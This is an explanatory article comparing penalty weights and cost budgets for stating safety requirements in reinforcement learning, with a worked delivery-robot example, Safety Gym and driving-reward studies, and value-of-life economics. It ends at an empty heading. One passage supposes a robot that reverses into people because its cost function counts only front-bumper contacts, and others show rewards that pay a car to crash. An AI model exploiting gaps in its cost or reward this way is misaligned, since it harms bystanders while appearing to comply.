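# Cost Budgets as Safety Requirements for Learned Systems

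## What penalty weights and cost budgets are

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. After each action, the software receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts the training algorithm makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. Engineers use reinforcement learning in robots, communication networks and power systems, where a system can receive high reward while doing harm. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that achieves high network throughput by flying too close to obstacles.

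An engineer has two main ways to reduce the harm a system does. The first is to choose an amount, the *penalty weight*, to subtract from the system's reward for each harm. The second is to set a *cost budget*, which caps the harm at, say, one collision per thousand trips on average, and have the system earn as much reward as it can under that cap. The two are closely related mathematically, and much training software converts a budget into a weight during training. But they are different numbers in different units, and specialists disagree about whether engineers, regulators and the public can learn more about the intended level of safety from a budget than from a weight.

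### Policies, episodes, rewards and costs

A trained system's *policy* is the rule it follows. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a mapping from each state of the world to probabilities over actions. When a pedestrian is two metres ahead, for example, a delivery robot's policy might be to brake with 98% probability and swerve with 2%. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, such as one trip, and the rewards in an episode add up to a total. Chance affects both the surroundings and the policy's actions, so the total usually differs between trips, and designers work with the average total over many episodes. This expected reward is usually written $J_r(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the policy.

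*Cost* is a number that designers record separately from reward whenever something unsafe happens. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In Safety Gym, the default cost at each time step is 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or bumping a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost per episode under a policy $\pi$ is $J_c(\pi)$.

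With a penalty weight $w$, training looks for the policy with the highest value of reward minus weighted cost:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi)$$

With a cost budget $d$, it looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the budget:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Researchers call the budgeted problem a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the framework to work by Eitan Altman in 1999, and it is still the standard one. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, starts from the same definition.

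The weight $w$ is an exchange rate, in units of reward per unit of cost. The budget $d$ is an amount of cost per episode, so if each collision has a cost of 1, the budget is a number of collisions per trip. Many papers discount, meaning that they count later events for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision 100 steps into the trip counts for about 0.37 of a collision at the start. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, notes that discounting a budget penalises later violations less. A discounted budget is no longer a number of collisions, so the example that follows leaves discounting out.

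### A delivery robot with four policies

In an invented example, a delivery robot makes half-hour trips through a town. It earns reward for quick deliveries, and each contact with a pedestrian adds 1 to the cost. Its engineers have four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Reward per trip | Contacts per trip | Score at w = 50 | Score at w = 100 | Score at w = 400 | Score at w = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
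| Slow | 6.0 | 0.001 | 5.95 | 5.90 | 5.60 | **5.40** |
| Steady | 8.0 | 0.005 | 7.75 | **7.50** | **6.00** | 5.00 |
| Fast | 9.0 | 0.02 | **8.00** | 7.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| Reckless | 9.5 | 0.10 | 4.50 | −0.50 | −30.50 | −50.50 |

A weight of 50 selects Fast, which scores 9.0 − 50 × 0.02 = 8.0 against 7.75 for Steady. The two scores are equal when 9.0 − 0.02*w* = 8.0 − 0.005*w*, which gives *w* = 1/0.015, or about 67. The same calculation for Steady and Slow gives 2/0.004 = 500, so every weight between about 67 and 500 selects Steady. An engineer who uses a weight of 400 penalizes each contact four times as heavily as one who uses 100, but both would deploy the same robot. Someone who saw only the weight, without the table, could not work out how often the robot hits people.

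A budget of 0.005 contacts per trip, or one contact in 200 trips, rules out Fast and Reckless. Slow and Steady both comply, and Steady earns more, so the engineers get Steady. Budgets are also coarse here, because any budget from 0.005 to just under 0.02 gives the same result as long as the robot sticks to a single policy. A budget can also be impossible to meet. None of the four policies meets a budget of 0.0005, whereas any weight, however large, selects a policy.

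If the engineers double the reward units, so that a delivery worth 1 point becomes worth 2, the four policies earn 12, 16, 18 and 19 and behave exactly as before. But every weight at which the choice of policy changes also doubles, so Steady now needs a weight between about 133 and 1,000. A weight left at 100 would select Fast, which has four times as many contacts as Steady, while the budget of 0.005 would still select Steady.

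Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) state in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy under a given budget unchanged but multiplies the matching weight by the same constant. They scaled the rewards in Safety Gym tasks up and down by a factor of 10. On a navigation task with a budget of 25, training went very differently at each scale until they added a correction for reward scale.

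A budget also depends on the units used to record cost. If the engineers recorded 10 per contact instead of 1, the budget would have to become 0.05. But people outside the project can count contacts, which they usually can't do with reward points.

### How training turns a budget into a weight

The straightforward way to find a penalty weight is to try several. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep over eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000, which led to a weight of 0.3 for a task called DarkRoom and 1 for a navigation task called PointGoal. The budgets in the same paper are set directly in units of cost, up to 15 per episode in DarkRoom and 50 in PointGoal.

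*Lagrangian training* automates the search. The engineer chooses the budget, and the algorithm adjusts the weight until the cost fits. Formally, it solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{w \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - w\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The inner minimum enforces the budget. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and increasing $w$ lowers the policy's score without limit. If a policy is within budget, setting $w$ to zero gives the lowest score, which is the plain reward. Papers usually write the weight as λ and call it the Lagrange multiplier.

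In practice the algorithm goes round a loop:

1. Start with a small weight.
2. Train the policy for a while by ordinary reinforcement learning, on reward minus weight times cost.
3. Measure the average cost per episode.
4. Add to the weight a small multiple of (measured cost − budget), never letting it fall below zero.
5. Go back to step 2.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the penalty weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy respects it, so training can return to the main task. In the example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the software library SafePO, the user enters a cost limit of 25. The weight starts at 0.001, and the program updates it from the cost of each episode.

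The delivery robot shows how the loop finds a weight without anyone having to guess it. The example uses a budget of 0.005, a starting weight of 0 and a multiple of 200, and it assumes that each round finds the best policy and measures its cost exactly. At weight 0 the best policy is Reckless, which is 0.095 over budget, so the weight rises to 19. At 19 the best policy is Fast, which is 0.015 over, so the weight rises by 3 per round. After sixteen such rounds the weight reaches 67 and Steady becomes the best policy. The excess is then zero, so the weight stops changing.

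A budget of 0.01 is harder to handle because no single policy in the table meets it exactly. The weight then hovers around 67, where Steady and Fast score the same, and the best policy keeps switching between them. The optimum is a mixture that runs Fast on one trip in three and Steady on the others, which averages exactly 0.01 contacts and 8.33 reward per trip. This is why CMDP theory has to allow randomised policies.

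In theory, searching over penalty weights reaches the same best reward as solving the budgeted problem directly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a proof of this property, known as having no "duality gap", for CMDPs. It also states that convergence to the best policy is guaranteed in the limit of infinite data.

In practice, training may not meet a budget exactly. Ray and colleagues ran PPO, a standard algorithm, on 18 Safety Gym tasks, with and without a Lagrangian budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The budget mostly enforced the limit, cutting the average excess cost to 2.6% of plain PPO's, but it also cut the reward to 24% of plain PPO's.

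Stooke and colleagues found that cost often swings above and below the budget during training. The penalty weight keeps growing while the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The policy then becomes too cautious, the weight drops, and the cycle starts again. To reduce the swings, they used a method from industrial control in which the weight also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a newer update rule that is also meant to damp the swings and includes both earlier rules as special cases.

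None of these rules guarantees that the final policy keeps to the budget, so someone still has to check the result. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the simple rule with the one from Stooke and colleagues, averaging over ten runs each. On one navigation task with a budget of 10, the simple rule ended at a cost of 9.1 and the Stooke rule at 27.5. With a budget of 25, they ended at 25.5 and 30.8. The results are worse when the budget is impossible to meet. When Roy and colleagues required that a simulated character never touch the ground, the weight kept growing and training collapsed, until they capped the weights.

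### Three things a budget may limit

"No more than 0.005" could limit several different quantities. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines separate problems for limits on expected total cost, expected time in unsafe states, and the probability of ever entering one.

By default, a cost budget limits the *expected count*, such as an average of 0.005 contacts per trip. A limit on the *probability of any event* instead applies to the fraction of trips with at least one contact. If Steady never has more than one contact per trip, one trip in 200 has a contact, and the two figures agree. If contacts come in clusters of five because the robot has trouble in crowds, only one trip in 1,000 has any contact, though the average is still 0.005.

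Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of any unsafe event is never higher than the expected number of unsafe events. A count budget of 0.005 therefore also keeps the probability at or below 0.005. A probability limit of 0.005 doesn't guarantee an equally low count, because a robot that made five contacts on each bad trip could meet that limit and still average 0.025 contacts per trip, five times as many.

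A limit on the *share of time spent unsafe* suits conditions that last, such as driving too close to people. If the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second within half a metre of a pedestrian, a budget of 1% of a half-hour trip allows 18 seconds. Roy and colleagues, who trained characters for video games, wrote all their requirements this way, such as that a character should avoid forbidden terrain 99% of the time. When episodes have a fixed length, the share is the count divided by the number of steps, so Safety Gym's budget of 25 per 1,000 steps is 2.5% of the time.

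All of these limits except the probability limit apply to averages, and *Physical AI* points out that an expected budget does not guarantee safety on any individual run. Some researchers therefore prefer to limit the cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or to use a chance constraint, which caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a stated level.

### Five views of how to state the requirement

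Supporters of budgets, including Ray and colleagues, hold that safety requirements should be separate from the task's goals, and that a limit on cost is the natural way to write them. Supporters of an explicit exchange rate between harm and benefit answer that every binding limit implies one anyway (the shadow price, or the extra reward that one more unit of cost would allow), so people should state it openly and argue about it. Supporters of tolerability bands want a limit that nobody may exceed, plus a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Critics of averages want the limit to apply to each episode, since a good average does not help the person in a bad one. Supporters of safety cases doubt that any single number can express the whole requirement, and ask developers for a structured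 argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

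## The case for budgets over penalty weights

In 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed budgets as the standard way to write safety requirements for reinforcement learning. Their argument starts from safety engineering in other fields, where engineers reduce harm by keeping a system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. This restricts what the system may do, whereas a penalty weight turns the restriction into a trade-off between avoiding hazards and finishing the task, and the designer has to decide in advance how much each counts against the other.

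### Choosing a weight before training

They object to weights mainly because a designer who knows how safe the system should be still can't work out which weight will make it so. There is "no invertible map" between the two that anyone can check before training. The table for the delivery robot serves as such a map, showing that a weight of 100 leads to one contact in 200 trips. But the engineers could fill it in only because they had already trained four policies and measured each one. Before training, they would have had to guess, at the risk that the robot would learn unsafe behavior if the weight was too small or might fail to learn anything if it was too large.

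A budget removes this guess, because the number the designer writes down is the intended level of safety. The designer still doesn't know how much meeting the budget will reduce reward, or whether any policy can meet it.

Ray and colleagues also object that even a fixed weight that is right for the finished policy does nothing to keep the robot safe while it learns. This matters little in a simulator but a great deal when robots learn among people, which they expected to become more common. They wrote that constraints solve this problem too, but later evidence is less encouraging. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tracked cost throughout training under four budget methods. On two navigation tasks, all four went noticeably over budget during training because the robot had to discover which behavior was unsafe before it could avoid it. On a task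 with a speed limit for a humanoid robot, one method's average overshoot during training was larger than the budget itself, though it finished within budget. With methods like these, the budget describes the finished policy but is a poor guide to cost during training.

### Saturation and transfer

Safety requirements also saturate. According to Ray and colleagues, there is generally a point at which the system meets the requirement and reducing the cost further no longer makes it meaningfully safer. The budget marks that point. Under a fixed weight, every further reduction in cost earns the same credit, however low the cost already is. At a weight of 600, for example, the delivery robot gives up 2 points of reward per trip to go from one contact in 200 trips to one in 1,000. If the town considers one in 200 safe enough, it gets slower deliveries without a meaningful gain in safety.

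The strength of this argument depends on the harm. It seems right for scuffed paintwork but wrong for pedestrians, who would surely regard one contact in 1,000 trips as meaningfully safer than one in 200. Supporters of tolerability bands object to budgets largely on these grounds.

Finally, Ray and colleagues expect cost functions, which describe what a system shouldn't do, to carry over between tasks better than reward functions, which describe what it should do. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, whereas a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. They offer this as a conjecture and leave experiments on transfer to others.

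A weaker version of the case for budgets doesn't depend on experiments. A city could require every delivery robot, street sweeper and lawnmower to stay below one contact in 200 trips, but it wouldn't make sense to require them all to use a penalty weight of 100, because each machine's reward is measured in different units.

### 343 training runs without a good policy

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to find penalty weights by trial and error. A simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. They gave each requirement its own penalty weight and tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained each policy for 3 million steps, then tested it on 1,000 episodes.

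| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All 7 policies met the requirement, and many also did well on the task |
| Marker and terrain | 49 | 2 policies met both requirements and did well on the task |
| Marker, terrain and energy | 343 | No policy met all three requirements and did well on the task |

The marker requirement was easy because looking at the marker barely interferes with reaching the goal. The forbidden terrain lies in the way, so a low weight led the character to cross it and a high weight distracted the character from the goal. Each added requirement also multiplies the number of weight combinations by seven.

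The search was coarse, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would help. Their result shows that an engineer could try 343 runs without finding good weights, but it doesn't prove that none existed. For people outside the project, the two successes among the 49 runs may be more informative than the failures. One used weights of 0.10 and 2.0, the other used 0.25 and 1.0, and both produced a character that met the same two requirements. Nobody could work out "90% of the time" or "99% of the time" from either pair.

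They then entered the percentages directly as budgets and used Lagrangian training to find the weights. This worked for each requirement on its own. With five requirements at once, including a speed limit and a rule about staying on the ground, the character met all five but failed completely at reaching the goal. They fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the character reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Budgets therefore needed some engineering too, but the fix was itself a requirement that a game designer could read. The same approach later worked with four behavioral requirements on a much larger map with buildings and uneven terrain, though training took up to 50 million steps.

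The percentages have a plain meaning because Roy and colleagues allow only *indicator costs*, 1-or-0 costs like those in Safety Gym, with one for each behavior. For such a cost $c_t$ at step $t$, with discount factor $\gamma$, the expected total is

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{behavior}), \qquad Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t$$

Here Pr(behavior) is the chance that the character shows the behavior at a randomly picked step, where discounting makes early steps more likely to be picked. Dividing the budget by $Z$ therefore gives a number between 0 and 1. In a long episode with a discount factor of 0.99, $Z$ is about 100, so a limit of 1% corresponds to a discounted budget of about 1. During training they dropped the discounting and used the share of steps in which the behavior occurred.

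Other costs lack this advantage. In one *CRAX* task, the cost grows with the square of how far a walking robot's foot goes into a hazard zone, and increases further if the robot falls over. A budget of 25 on that scale doesn't correspond to a quantity of any one thing, so an outsider would learn about as little from it as from a penalty weight.

### How many crashes published driving rewards accept

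Penalty weights carry some information about safety if you know the rest of the reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out what published weights imply. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully specified its problem, so they wrote to the papers' researchers for the missing details.

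For nine of the ten reward functions, the total reward could be calculated for three trips: one where the car reaches its destination, one where it drives well and then crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked. In seven of the nine, the crash earned more than staying parked. Without the one written for a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody, the crash still earned more in six of eight. For example, the reward function in the 2017 paper on the driving simulator CARLA pays 1 point per meter of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. On a one-kilometer trip, a car that crashes halfway earns about 501 points, and a parked car earns 0.

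For the other two reward functions, Knox and colleagues calculated an *indifference point*, the success rate at which setting off earns the same on average as staying parked. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip and $p$ is the probability of arriving safely, then

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

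At that rate there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. The distance per collision is therefore

$$\Bigl(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\Bigr) \times \text{trip length}$$

One of the two reward functions comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It deducts 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 meters.

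1. A successful crossing takes 20 steps and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
2. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
3. A parked car waits out the 20-second time limit, which is 100 steps, and earns −1.
4. The indifference point is *p* = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.
5. That is about five safe crossings per crash, or one collision every 0.11 km.

This reward function gives a car that crashes on just under one crossing in six the same score as a car that stays parked. That break-even rate is hard to guess from the penalty of 10 alone, and it also depends on the time limit. With the 60-second limit that the same researchers used for intersections with blocked views, the parked car would earn −3, and the break-even rate would rise to about one crossing in three if everything else stayed the same. Lowering the rate to one in 10,000 under the original time limit would have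 required raising the penalty from 10 to about 18,000.

The most cautious of the nine reward functions has an indifference point of roughly one collision per kilometer. Knox and colleagues compared this with the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers, which they roughly estimated by multiplying that age group's crash risk by 37. Even under this reward function, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would be acceptable.

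These figures don't predict how often the trained cars crash. A policy with fewer crashes scores higher under the intersection reward, so training could produce a much safer car than the indifference point suggests. The trip lengths are partly guesswork, and the human figures include only police-recorded collisions, though neither problem could plausibly account for a factor of 2,000.

A better defense is that researchers kept the penalties low on purpose, because a car that faces a huge penalty early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers could start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. They also found that all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The weights in those papers were chosen to make training work, so they are poor evidence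 of how much risk the researchers considered acceptable.

Knox and colleagues recommend better reward functions, perhaps with every outcome measured in money, rather than budgets. But to calculate the tolerated collision rate, they needed the full reward function, the time limit, the trip length and a good deal of correspondence. A budget of one collision per 100,000 km would have given that rate directly.

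### When the cost itself is wrong

Critics answer that a budget only moves the difficulty to the cost function, which someone still has to write. A robot can stay within its budget while doing harm that the cost function leaves out. If the delivery robot detects contacts only with its front bumper, it can reverse into people without adding to its cost. Ray and colleagues discuss this criticism in terms of alignment, the problem of getting a system to behave as its users intend. Much alignment research tries to avoid handwritten safety rules and instead use human judgments to learn what people want.

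They reply that the two approaches fit together. Techniques that learn a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function, and a budget can then limit the learned cost. They also suspect that safety requirements would be easier to learn separately from the task, because learning algorithms generally need less data when they can exploit a problem's structure.

Most of the criticism is right, since a budget on a badly chosen cost is still a bad requirement, but it applies equally to penalties. A penalty weight multiplies the same cost function, so the robot with the faulty bumper would reverse into people under either system. A designer who uses a weight has to get the cost function right and also work out how much reward to give up for a given reduction in cost.

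### How closely training keeps to a budget

The other, more practical objection is that training may miss the budget. The published number would then be false, and people who relied on it would be worse off than if they had seen only a weight they knew they couldn't interpret.

The 2019 results gave some grounds for this worry. The Lagrangian version of PPO came close to the Safety Gym budget, and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, a related algorithm, came closer, with 1.8% of plain PPO's excess cost. But Ray and colleagues also tested Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam had helped develop two years earlier specifically to enforce constraints, and it left 59% of the excess in place. It also kept 78% of plain PPO's reward, while the Lagrangian version of TRPO kept 33%. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO roughly kept to the budget but earned no reward.

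Newer methods do better, though unevenly. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost budget of 25 per episode and ten runs each. For each algorithm, the table shows on how many of these 24 task versions the finished policy stayed within the budget, and on how many it earned the highest reward while doing so.

| Algorithm | Treatment of cost | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 8) | Hard (of 8) | Highest reward within budget (of 24) |
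|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the penalty weight in a loop | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update and bounds the cost | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the weight by the rule from Stooke and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises the penalty while the policy is over budget | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
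| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward, with no budget | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the policy's inputs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget on 23 of 24 tasks, but it was usually too cautious to earn the highest reward. The number of tasks on which PPO-Cost, the penalty approach, stayed within the budget fell from seven to two as the tasks got harder. This fits the argument about weights, since a trade-off that is safe on an easy course may not be safe on a crowded one. When Tomilin and colleagues changed the budget to 15 or 35, PPO-Lagrangian adapted to the new budget on every task. Tightening the budget by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it.

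Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, found PPO-Lagrangian somewhat less dependable on a different set of nine tasks. With a budget of 25, its final cost ranged from 22.0 to 30.5, and it ended over budget on four tasks, three of them by less than 2. They attribute the violations to the weight's delayed response. Their algorithm adds an immediate correction whenever the policy is over budget. To avoid overshooting, the correction is gentler where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost. The algorithm finished within budget on all nine tasks, at costs between 4.8 and 24.5, although they chose the strength of the correction separately for walking and navigation tasks.

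A reader who sees a budget of 25 in work like this can expect a final cost near or below that if the researchers used one of the better methods. Much smaller budgets are harder to train for. In Safety Gym, the simpler robots completed 30 episodes between updates. If the delivery robot trained in rounds of 30 trips and hit someone on exactly one trip in 200, about 86% of the rounds would contain no contact, so the measured cost would be zero and the algorithm would lower the penalty weight. In most of the other rounds, it would measure one contact in 30 trips, more than six times the budget, and raise the weight sharply. Longer rounds would make the measurement less noisy, but the robot would need 200 trips between updates to expect even one contact.

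## The case for putting an explicit price on harm

A budget of 0.005 contacts per trip lets the delivery robot hit someone five times per 1,000 trips. All four of its policies cause some contacts, so a town that wanted none would have to keep the robot parked. By choosing 0.005, the town accepts some harm in return for deliveries. Many economists object that the budget shows how much harm the town accepted but not what it got in return. The town may have given up very little or a great deal to avoid the last contact. These economists would rather officials stated what avoiding a contact is worth, defended that figure, and let it determine the number of contacts.

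A budget also treats harm unevenly. The robot gets no credit for avoiding a contact while it is below the cap, and no amount of reward can justify a contact that would exceed it. Few people think the sixth contact in 1,000 trips is very different from the fifth. Governments that appraise roads and hospitals usually put a price on risk instead. *The Green Book 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, warns that an appraisal without such a price would in effect treat human safety as worth nothing.

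### The shadow price of a budget

Every budget $d$ implies a price, which engineers can calculate if they know $V(d)$, the best expected reward under each budget. This shadow price is the slope $V'(d)$, the extra reward per unit of extra cost allowed.

As the delivery robot's budget rises from 0.005 to 0.02, the best reward it can get by mixing Steady and Fast rises from 8.0 to 9.0. The slope, 1/0.015, is the shadow price, so at a budget of 0.01 it is about 67 reward points per contact. The shadow price is 500 between Slow and Steady and about 6 between Fast and Reckless. Above 0.10 it is zero, because even Reckless complies.

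Lagrangian training also settled on a weight of about 67 for the budget of 0.01. To see why the two numbers agree, let $L(w)$ be the best score at penalty weight $w$:

$$L(w) = \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi)$$

The budget doesn't appear in $L(w)$. If there is no duality gap, the best reward under the budget is

$$V(d) = \min_{w \ge 0} \; \bigl[L(w) + w\,d\bigr]$$

The weight that achieves this minimum is the Lagrange multiplier, $w^*$. Now change the budget by a small amount $\delta$ and keep the old weight. The old weight may no longer be the minimizing one, so it gives an upper limit on the new best reward:

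$$V(d+\delta) \;\le\; L(w^*) + w^*(d+\delta) \;=\; V(d) + w^*\delta$$

Loosening the budget ($\delta > 0$) gains at most $w^*$ per unit, and tightening it ($\delta < 0$) loses at least $w^*$ per unit. The multiplier $w^*$ therefore lies between the slope just above the budget and the slope just below it. When those slopes are equal, the multiplier is the shadow price.

They are equal at 0.01 but not at exactly 0.005, where loosening the budget gains 67 points per contact and tightening it loses 500. Any weight between 67 and 500 is a valid multiplier there, so the budget implies a range of prices. The result also assumes that the robot can mix policies. If it had to use a single policy, Steady would still be the best choice at a budget slightly above 0.01, so the slope would be zero and the multiplier of 67 would no longer measure it. In practice, the final weight in a training log is only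 an estimate of the shadow price, and a poor one if the weight is still fluctuating.

### Two cities with different budgets

Suppose two cities use this robot for the same number of trips. The first sets a budget of 0.003 contacts per trip and the second sets 0.01. Neither budget looks unreasonable, but the shadow price is 500 in the first city and 67 in the second.

If the second city gives 0.001 of its allowance to the first, total contacts don't change. The first city gains 0.50 points per trip and the second loses about 0.07, for a net gain of about 0.43. The cities could do better still by both using Steady.

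| Arrangement | Budget in first city | Budget in second city | Contacts per 1,000 trips in each city, added together | Reward per trip, added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 0.003 | 0.010 | 13 | 15.33 |
| After moving 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 13 | 15.77 |
| Steady in both cities | 0.005 | 0.005 | 10 | 16.00 |

When both cities use Steady, the robots hit people three fewer times and earn more reward. Any single price between 67 and 500 points per contact would have led both cities to choose Steady. This is the best argument for prices, because inconsistent budgets can cause contacts that benefit nobody, which should persuade even someone who cares only about safety.

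The cities might have good reasons to differ. If the first has many frail residents, a contact there does more harm, and a higher price makes sense. But then the city could state that price and the reason for it. Residents can't tell from budgets of 0.003 and 0.01 alone whether the difference is deliberate.

### The value of a statistical life

Many governments already publish a price for risks of death, usually called the *value of a statistical life*. It is the total amount a large group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risks that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

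Economists estimate the figure mainly by comparing wages in dangerous jobs with wages in similar but safer ones, or by asking people in surveys what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. If workers want an extra $1,420 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value is again $14.2 million. But workers may not know the risks or may have no safer job to move to, and survey respondents often struggle with tiny probabilities.

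The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million for 2012 to reflect changes in prices and real incomes.

The British figures are lower. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the cost to individuals of a fatal workplace accident at £2,012,000 in 2025 prices, including £1,694,000 in human costs. This excludes costs to employers and the government. *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), a parliamentary answer from HM Treasury, gives £70,000 in 2020–21 prices as the value British appraisers use for a *quality-adjusted life year*, which is a year in full health or a longer period in worse health.

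The cities can check their budgets against a figure like this. Suppose that one contact in 10,000 is fatal and that a reward point represents $10 of value to customers. If only deaths are counted, the American figure implies a price of $1,420 per contact, or 142 points, and Steady is the best choice at that price. The first city's budget implies $5,000 per contact, or $50 million per death, which is too strict by the American standard. The second city's budget implies about $6.7 million per death, which is too lax by the same standard.

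### What 587 life-saving measures cost

The best-known evidence that real safety decisions are inconsistent is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995). It collected published economic analyses of 587 American measures that reduce the risk of early death, from vaccinations to emission controls. It then calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved, adjusting the original estimates where possible so that all used the same definitions.

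Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, but it was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. John Graham, who led the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, called this pattern of spending "statistical murder". In a follow-up study of 185 measures, he and Tengs estimated that moving money to the cheaper ones could save 60,200 more lives a year at no extra cost.

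In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) showed that much of this spending never happened. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the first study controlled toxins, and no regulator had put any of the nine into effect. Nobody had proposed the most expensive one, which would have controlled chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. The Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study. Yet Tengs and Graham treated at least 59 of the other 79 as at least partly in effect, so their calculation may have reallocated money that nobody was spending.

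The list also included some measures more than once. One estimate put the cost of controlling arsenic from glass plants at $2.3 million per year of life saved, and another at $51 million. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appeared five times in the follow-up study.

Heinzerling also objected to how the studies counted benefits. The studies left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which environmental rules often aim to prevent. They also counted years of life instead of lives and discounted future years by 5% annually, so a year of life 42 years away counted as about an eighth of a year. Toxin controls mostly prevent cancers that appear late in life, so both choices made those controls look worse.

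Tengs (2002) defended the work in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*. According to Heinzerling (2002) in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, Tengs argued that experts the researchers consulted had said firms adopted some controls voluntarily, and that non-environmental measures had uncounted benefits too. Tengs also pointed out that five extra years count the same for an old person as for a young one. Heinzerling answered that people with only five years to gain are mostly old or sick, and that Tengs still hadn't said which controls firms had adopted.

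Heinzerling's criticism seriously weakens the claim about 60,200 lives. Regulators often rejected the most expensive measures because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits, which suggests that they already considered prices. The study is better evidence that economic estimates vary enormously, which is a problem for supporters of prices. Two analysts' estimates for the same arsenic rule differed by a factor of 22.

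### A driving reward in dollars

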